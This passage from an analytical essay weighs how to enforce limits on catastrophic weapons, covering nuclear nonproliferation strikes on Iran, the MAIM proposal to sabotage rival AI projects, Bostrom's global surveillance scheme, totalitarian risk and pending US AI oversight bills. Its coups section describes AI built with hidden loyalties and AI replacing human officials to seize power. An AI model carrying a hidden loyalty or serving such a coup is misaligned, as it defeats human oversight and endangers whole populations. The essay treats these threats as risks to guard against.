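| Chemical | yes | Syria's attacks | threatened, negotiated, then bombed |
| Biological | no | the Soviet program | complained, mostly in private |

Inspectors can tell states that somebody has cheated, but states still have to decide whether to do anything about it.

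### States that appoint themselves enforcers

Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, in June 1981. The Security Council condemned the attack unanimously but imposed no penalty. Saddam Hussein then put far more money and people into a secret nuclear weapons program, which inspectors uncovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. But Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

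The attack on Iran in 2025 was much larger. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, though it did not authorize force. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Francois Murphy of Reuters (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has not told the IAEA what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Before the strikes it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

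The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but inspectors lost track of the uranium and have not been back to the bombed sites. Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026) reported the agency chief's assurance in June 2026. Five months later he told the board that the only inspections in the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is. On 7 December, PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, quoted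 the country's nuclear chief as saying that Iranian experts could rebuild what the strikes had damaged.

This resembles polycentric enforcement in that several states can punish a violator and none of them is supreme. Iceland's chieftains also enforced the law themselves and chose cases that suited them. But an Icelandic court first decided whom people could lawfully attack, whereas the Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq. The enforcement is also unequal. The United States has nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly does, while Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when they were bombed. Nobody has tried to disarm North Korea by force since it first tested a nuclear weapon.

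The system for controlling nuclear weapons is closer to rule by the strongest, and it gives threatened governments a reason to get a bomb quickly. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya gave up his nuclear program in 2003, and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons. Sanctions and export controls are more polycentric, since many states take part and no state can impose them worldwide alone, but they work slowly.

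### Sabotaging a rival's AI

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states deter one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They feared that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, could dominate all the others or lose control of the AI. Rivals would start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers if nothing else worked.

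The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program, and argue that states will be tempted to attack rivals' AI projects anyway and that clear warnings and inspections would make this less chaotic.

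Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, while under MAIM both sides must stay ready to strike first. He adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is an obvious red line, as Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, but AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at a huge number of AIs designing the next generation without human help. They add that vague threats can still deter. MIRI, a nonprofit that favors halting advanced AI, replies in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a country could approach this line in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI also expects sabotage to delay projects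 rather than stop them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

Governments may not see a breakthrough coming. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. False alarms are just as dangerous. If analysts judge a rival's progress every month and have a 1 percent chance of wrongly seeing an emergency each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 70 percent.

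Better security could make the threat more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if states can no longer sabotage a project secretly or with cyberattacks, they have only missiles left. Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack and make their own societies harder to damage.

The comparison with Iran is the weakest part of the case for MAIM, because China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. MIRI's alternative is more promising because it would set limits earlier, on advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. Like bomb material, these are scarce and fairly easy to find, but the limits would be weaker if AI needed less computing power.

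### Why a middling advantage for attackers can be worst

New weapons might favor attackers much more than today's do. Bressler and colleagues find that states do best when defense is much stronger than offense, worst when neither has much advantage, and somewhat better than that when offense is much stronger. Most theorists instead expect states to be worse off the more weapons favor offense.

In their model an attacker with arms A beats a defender with arms D with probability

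bA/(bA + D),

where b is the advantage of attacking. At b = 1, equal forces have equal chances. If an attack doesn't settle a war, the fighting continues with another operation. An operation ends in stalemate with probability 1/(b + 1), so a war takes (b + 1)/b operations on average.

| Advantage of attacking (b) | Arms a defender needs to keep an attacker's chance at 25% | What 10% more arms adds to an equal attacker's chance | Average operations in a war |
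|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 times the attacker's | 0.8 points | 11 |
| 1 | 3 times | 2.4 points | 2 |
| 10 | 30 times | 0.8 points | 1.1 |

When b is low, a small army is enough to deter an attack. As b rises, states must spend more on arms to keep the peace, until they can no longer deter an attack. War is worst around b = 1, because extra arms make the most difference there and each side puts its resources into them. When b is high, striking first matters more than having the larger army, so wars are smaller and end sooner, and the winner has no rival left to arm against.

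Bressler and colleagues cite the king of Qin, who conquered the other Chinese kingdoms in the nine years to 221 BC, after siege engines had made city walls less useful. If the researchers are right, weapons that strongly favor attackers may benefit states in the long run by ending the anarchy among them.

This is a weak reason for optimism. The model has only two states, and it leaves out accidental nuclear war, harm to bystanders and the danger that the winner governs badly. Leaders also tend to overestimate how well offense will work, as they did in 1914, and then get a long war instead of a short one. And if the Pyrrhic victory condition holds, no attack is worthwhile, however large b is. Bressler and colleagues think the condition may hold today for much of the world because of nuclear weapons, though good missile defenses could change that.

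### From nine states to millions of people

The Pyrrhic victory condition restrains a government that would suffer from the war it started, but c may be close to zero for someone who expects to die in the attack or to escape unnoticed.

| Restraint | With nine nuclear states | With millions of capable people |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | strong | fails against people who can hide or want to die |
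| Small numbers | leaders can negotiate with each other | gone |
| Known addresses | radar can trace a missile | a germ may be impossible to trace |
| Scarce materials | strong | survives for nuclear bombs, mostly not for germs or software |
| Treaties | bind those who stay in | work only through governments |
| Inspection | workable | needs a vast staff or mass surveillance |

If each of nine states has a 0.1 percent chance of using its weapons in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 0.9 percent. The million capable people considered earlier were each a thousand times less likely to attack, yet the chance of at least one attempt was 63 percent. Large numbers also make inspection harder. The IAEA has roughly one inspector for every five facilities it covers, and at that ratio a million small laboratories would need about 200,000 inspectors.

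States could instead police their own residents and hold one another responsible for failures, much as Somali clans do with their members. In 2004 the Security Council required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups, but it set no penalty for failing. The United States used force to hold a host government responsible in 2001, when the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden. It overthrew them within months, but they retook Afghanistan 20 years later.

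Such threats work only if victims can tell where an attack came from. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI, working mostly in its own country, took nearly seven years to identify the Army scientist it held responsible. A government that had to find a hidden laboratory abroad could easily blame the wrong country.

Most governments would want to stop their citizens from releasing a plague even without threats from other states, because it would kill their own people too. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty while they were enemies. But some governments cannot police their territory, and others protect people who are useful to them. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea for years. Pakistan's president pardoned him after he confessed on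 television in 2004. The government kept him under house arrest but refused to let foreign investigators question him. Other states could not safely force Pakistan to hand him over, because it already had nuclear weapons, which he had helped it build.

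## Would an enforcer strong enough for the task be the greater danger?

An enforcer that could stop every dangerous person would have to watch almost everyone and be able to overrule any government, even a nuclear-armed one like Pakistan's. Bostrom calls his version the "High-tech Panopticon", after a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that one guard could watch every inmate.

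### What complete prevention would demand

In Bostrom's scheme, everyone wears a device around the neck that has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. He gives it a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Both AI and people monitor the officers. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can observe them, which includes most buildings and cars. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation.

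Bostrom calculates that if the scheme cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world output. The total would be about $1.1 trillion. He assumes the $140 rather than estimating it, but he thinks that falling prices for cameras and computing may soon make the scheme affordable, and that savings from reduced ordinary crime might repay the cost.

Mistakes would be a bigger problem than money. If the AI wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of 8 billion wearers each day, it would raise 800,000 false alarms daily. If 8,000 people a year prepared an attack and each set off one true alarm, officers would see about 22 true alarms a day, or one for every 36,000 false ones. At ten minutes per alarm, about 17,000 officers on duty each day could check them all. But if they wrongly arrested one in 1,000 of the innocent people they checked, they would make about 290,000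 wrongful arrests a year, or 36 for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. He is probably right, but frightened people may support a policy they would reject in calmer times.

Bostrom writes that his paper says "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of such policing or of strong global governance, because people already know them well. He does mention that despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views, and a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he does not weigh these dangers against the benefits. His argument also doesn't require the world's consent. He says that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower strong enough to impose the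 system on everybody else would suffice.

### How many people governments have killed

In a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He cites estimates of 65 million in Maoist China, 25 million under the Nazis and 20 million in the Soviet Union. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by 80,000 Hours, also puts the total at over 100 million. The political scientist R. J. Rummel counted killings by all kinds of governments and estimated 169 million for 1900 to 1987, excluding battle deaths. He later raised his figure for the century to 262 million.

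Historians dispute these totals. Caplan's Chinese and Soviet figures come from *The Black Book of Communism* (1997). Two of its main contributors, Nicolas Werth and Jean-Louis Margolin, publicly accused its editor of straining to reach a total of 100 million deaths. Werth's own estimate for the Soviet Union was 15 million. Tomislav Dulić, a historian of the Balkans, found that Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia relied on poor sources and were far too high.

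Much of the disagreement is about famine. Caplan attributes 30 million deaths to the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, and other estimates range from about 15 million to 45 million. Mao's policies caused the famine, but he probably did not set out to starve people, so some historians do not count these deaths as killing. Timothy Snyder counts only deliberate killings of noncombatants and arrives at about 11 million for Nazi Germany and 6 million for Stalin's Soviet Union.

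Even the lower counts run to tens of millions of deaths. Rummel's first total equals about 70 deaths per 100,000 people a year worldwide, close to the rate at which fighting killed Somalis during the calmer years when they had no state. But most governments killed few of their own residents, while the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of about a quarter of Cambodia's people in under four years. The same share of the world's population would be 2 billion people, and a world government that killed that many would be well above the 15 percent that Bostrom counts as the devastation of civilization.

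### Why a world tyranny might never end

The worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last long, and Caplan asks whether this was luck. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors would not keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Both regimes had been very secure even while millions starved, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

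Caplan concludes that the main threat to a totalitarian regime is a doubter who rises to the top. Doubters arise partly because high officials can see that people in freer countries live better. A regime can shut out the world, as Communist Albania did, but it then falls behind its neighbors, who may eventually become strong enough to overthrow it. Under a world government, officials would have no better country to look to, and the government could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

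Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not fall, and 25 percent if it falls to one. He admits that these figures are guesses. He has only a few regimes to generalize from, and one of them fell in a war it started. But his explanation of how foreign examples undermined the Soviet leadership is plausible, and a world state would remove those examples. In a 2008 Econlib post, he warned that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could be preparing a worse one.

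Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than today's arrangement. Caplan agrees that a world government would probably begin democratically, but he worries that nothing outside could correct it if it decayed. When he summarized his argument on Econlib (2005), one reader warned that politicians already ignore constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Another reader, Herb Kahler, replied that a would-be world despot would have no army to seize more power with and no foreign enemy to use as an excuse.

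The warning about such an enforcer is stronger than the reply to it. Almost 3 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and its government had to build the Berlin Wall to stop more from leaving. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* stresses that people could not "vote with their feet" in this way against a world government. In Kahler's account, a world despot would lack an army, but an enforcer able to overrule every government would have something at least as strong.

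### Seizing power with fewer people

Dictators have always needed many people to obey them. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need for human obedience.

They describe three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to him. Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into AI that armies and governments later rely on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

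Suppose a coup needs 100 people to carry out illegal orders, and each has a 95 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is 0.6 percent. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only ten people, the chance is 60 percent.

An enforcer that already watched everyone would make the plotters' work much easier, because they would not have to build a secret police force. AI would also help them stay in power. Caplan doubted that better surveillance alone would make tyranny last longer, because it would not reveal secret doubters within the ruling party. But a ruler whose officials were mostly AI would have far fewer potential doubters.

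Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, having third parties inspect it for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. Sharing access protects against coups by insiders but can help outsiders attempt them. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos will spread to other companies and eventually to open models. A smaller group could then disrupt a country at a critical moment.

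A world enforcer could also fail without anybody capturing it. In July 2024, a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million computers around the world. A system that watched everybody could fail everywhere in the same way. An enforcer might also miss attacks it was meant to prevent if its officials were too afraid of it to report bad news. Caplan notes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

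### Weighing the two risks

Suppose an enforcer lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by x and raises the yearly chance of a tyranny by y. If C is the loss from a catastrophe and T is the loss from a tyranny, the enforcer does more good than harm when

xC > yT, or x/y > T/C.

Both losses depend on how bad each year is and how many years pass before people recover. Suppose either outcome makes each year half as good as an ordinary one. People would lose the equivalent of 25 ordinary years if they recovered after 50 years, and 500 if recovery took 1,000. Extinction would mean losing all 1,000 years.

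Caplan's estimate of 25 percent for a world with a single government equals about 0.03 percent a year over a thousand years. In the last column, y is this annual rate.

| Catastrophe | Tyranny | x must be more than | With y at 0.03% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| recovery after 50 years | ends after 50 years | y | 0.03% |
| recovery after 50 years | lasts 1,000 years | 20y | 0.6% |
| extinction | ends after 50 years | y/40 | 0.00075% |
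| extinction | lasts 1,000 years | y/2 | 0.015% |

The number of people capable of an attack also matters. If they attack and succeed as often as assumed earlier, 10,000 capable people create a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. An enforcer that stops 90 percent of otherwise successful attacks lowers this risk by 0.09 percentage points, which is too little to justify the enforcer if the catastrophe is recoverable and the tyranny would last 1,000 years. With 100,000 capable people, x is 0.9 percent, which is enough. But if y is ten times Caplan's figure, x has to be more than 6 percent, so the enforcer isn't justified even with 100,000 capable people.

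Nobody knows y to within a factor of ten, so this arithmetic cannot settle the question, but it does show that people who fear extinction should accept a much more dangerous enforcer than people who fear a terrible but recoverable plague. The exception, which Caplan raises, is that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If each year under it were bad enough to cancel half a good year, T would be 1,500, and even an enforcer that prevented extinction would need x to exceed 1.5y.

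Two easily overlooked effects work in opposite directions. If surveillance radicalizes people, as Ćirković worries, x would be smaller. An enforcer that stopped 90 percent of attacks but doubled the number of attackers would cut the risk by only 80 percent. But y should include only the tyranny risk that the enforcer adds, and some risk exists without one, because people might accept a tyrant after the first great attack. Bostrom argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times could make tyranny less likely by preventing a worse one begun in a panic. He adds that the dangerous knowledge might spread within hours or days, so building the system only after the danger appeared could be too late. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" has its own risk.

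The result in the table changes by a factor of twenty depending on whether people can undo a tyranny. An enforcer that people could dismantle within a few decades would therefore be much easier to justify, even if it stopped fewer attacks.

### Smaller enforcers

An enforcer could have enough power to stop some attackers without having enough to rule everybody.

| Limit on the enforcer | Whom it would stop | Whom it would miss |
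|---|---|---|
| controls only scarce inputs | people who need bomb material or thousands of AI chips | people who can use common materials, and trusted insiders |
| may act only against listed weapons | people using a known weapon | the first people to use a new one |
| loses its powers on a fixed date | people who act before then | people who wait |
| needs several bodies to agree | people whom every body considers dangerous | people whom one body protects, and fast attackers |
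| sees only apparent violations | people following a known recipe | people with an unfamiliar method |
| steps in only when local bodies fail | people whom local police notice | people who move somewhere careless |
| puts tags only on listed suspects | suspects | people nobody suspects |

Control of scarce inputs has the best record. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had a nuclear weapon, and an official who guards plutonium gains no power over newspapers or elections. Bostrom suggests a similar approach for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA for everyone instead of selling the machines that make it. This would strengthen the screening of orders, but insiders would remain dangerous. The Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters worked with anthrax as part of his job.

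Narrow mandates tend to widen. In 2001 Congress passed the Patriot Act, mainly to fight terrorism, and one section let police search a home and tell the owner later. In 2013, fewer than 1 percent of requests for such searches concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs. Expiry dates work a little better, but they restrain only an enforcer that somebody else could remove. Sixteen of the law's powers were due to end in 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent, but it let the other two lapse in 2020. Republican Rome gave its dictators at most six months, and for about three centuries they stepped down. Sulla then took the office without a time limit, after his army had captured the city.

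Requiring several bodies to agree makes abuse harder but can also block action in an emergency. Suppose each of three bodies has a 1 percent chance of being under a tyrant's control and a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing to act in an emergency.

| Bodies that must agree | Chance that a tyrant can use the system | Chance that it fails in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| any one | 3% | 0.01% |
| any two | 0.03% | 0.7% |
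| all three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring two of the three looks like the best compromise. But these figures hold only if the bodies are independent, which they would not be if the same president appointed all three.

Monitoring that reveals only violations would protect privacy best. Bostrom imagines a system that would give officials only the information they legitimately needed. Nielsen asks whether people could build "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have now. He notes that most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among groups with different motives, and he finds this encouraging because it means obvious safeguards remain untried.

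The weak point is the list of violations. In 2021 Apple announced software that would check photos being uploaded to its cloud storage against a list of known child abuse images and reveal nothing about other photos. Critics warned that governments could demand additions to the list, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. To guard against this, several independent bodies would have to approve every change to such a list, but that would also make it slower to add a new weapon.

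Local bodies know their residents, and people can move away from a bad one, but a higher body must be able to step in when they fail. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent the army to escort them in. That was a good use of an enforcer of last resort, but it worked because Arkansas could not resist the army. Local bodies strong enough to resist a tyrant at the center could also stop a legitimate central government from shutting down a dangerous laboratory.

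Bostrom also mentions putting tags only on people of "heightened concern". If 1 percent of the world's people wore them, the cost would fall to about $11 billion a year, and everyone else would keep their privacy. But if the list included only half the plotters, the system could stop at most half the attacks. People who discovered they were on the list might also become more hostile.

All these limits work better when the weapon depends on something rare. If anyone could make it from common materials, a limited enforcer would miss many attackers, and only something close to the full Panopticon would achieve a large x.

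### Blocking dangerous AI models

Members of the US Congress are considering a narrow enforcer for AI. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill to require independent audits and transparency reports from large AI developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that this bill, the FRONTIER Act, went from discussion draft to introduction in only seven weeks.

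*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major proposals that existed by early December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

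Such a regulator would be only as good as its staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about an earlier proposal to test models before release. It also suggests that, with only about five leading companies to examine, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Andrew Freedman of the organization Fathom, whom Capitol Releases quotes in support of the FRONTIER Act, would rather have private verifiers compete. Competition could make the tests better, but it could also make them more lenient if developers chose and paid their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

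The power to block models is much less dangerous than the power to watch everyone, but officials could still abuse it. They could block a model because its maker had criticized the president. They could also keep using a model they had blocked for the public, which would give them the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Congress could reduce this danger by barring agencies from using any model they had blocked and by letting courts and outside inspectors check for abuse.

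These bills could do little about a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies. A regulator can stop an American company from publishing a model's weights, but American law gives the government little control over developers abroad, and many of the best open models are Chinese. If open models continue to trail the leaders by four to seven months, as AISI found in 2026, blocking an American model would delay the spread of its abilities by roughly that long. Software companies could fix many flaws in that time, but it would be too short to refit buildings against an engineered disease.

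To delay the spread for longer, the United States would need other countries to restrict their own developers, or would have to limit those countries' supply of AI chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, which are scarce enough for governments to track. Running a finished model takes far fewer, and smaller models can run on a home computer. The government would have to search private homes to find everyone using these smaller models.
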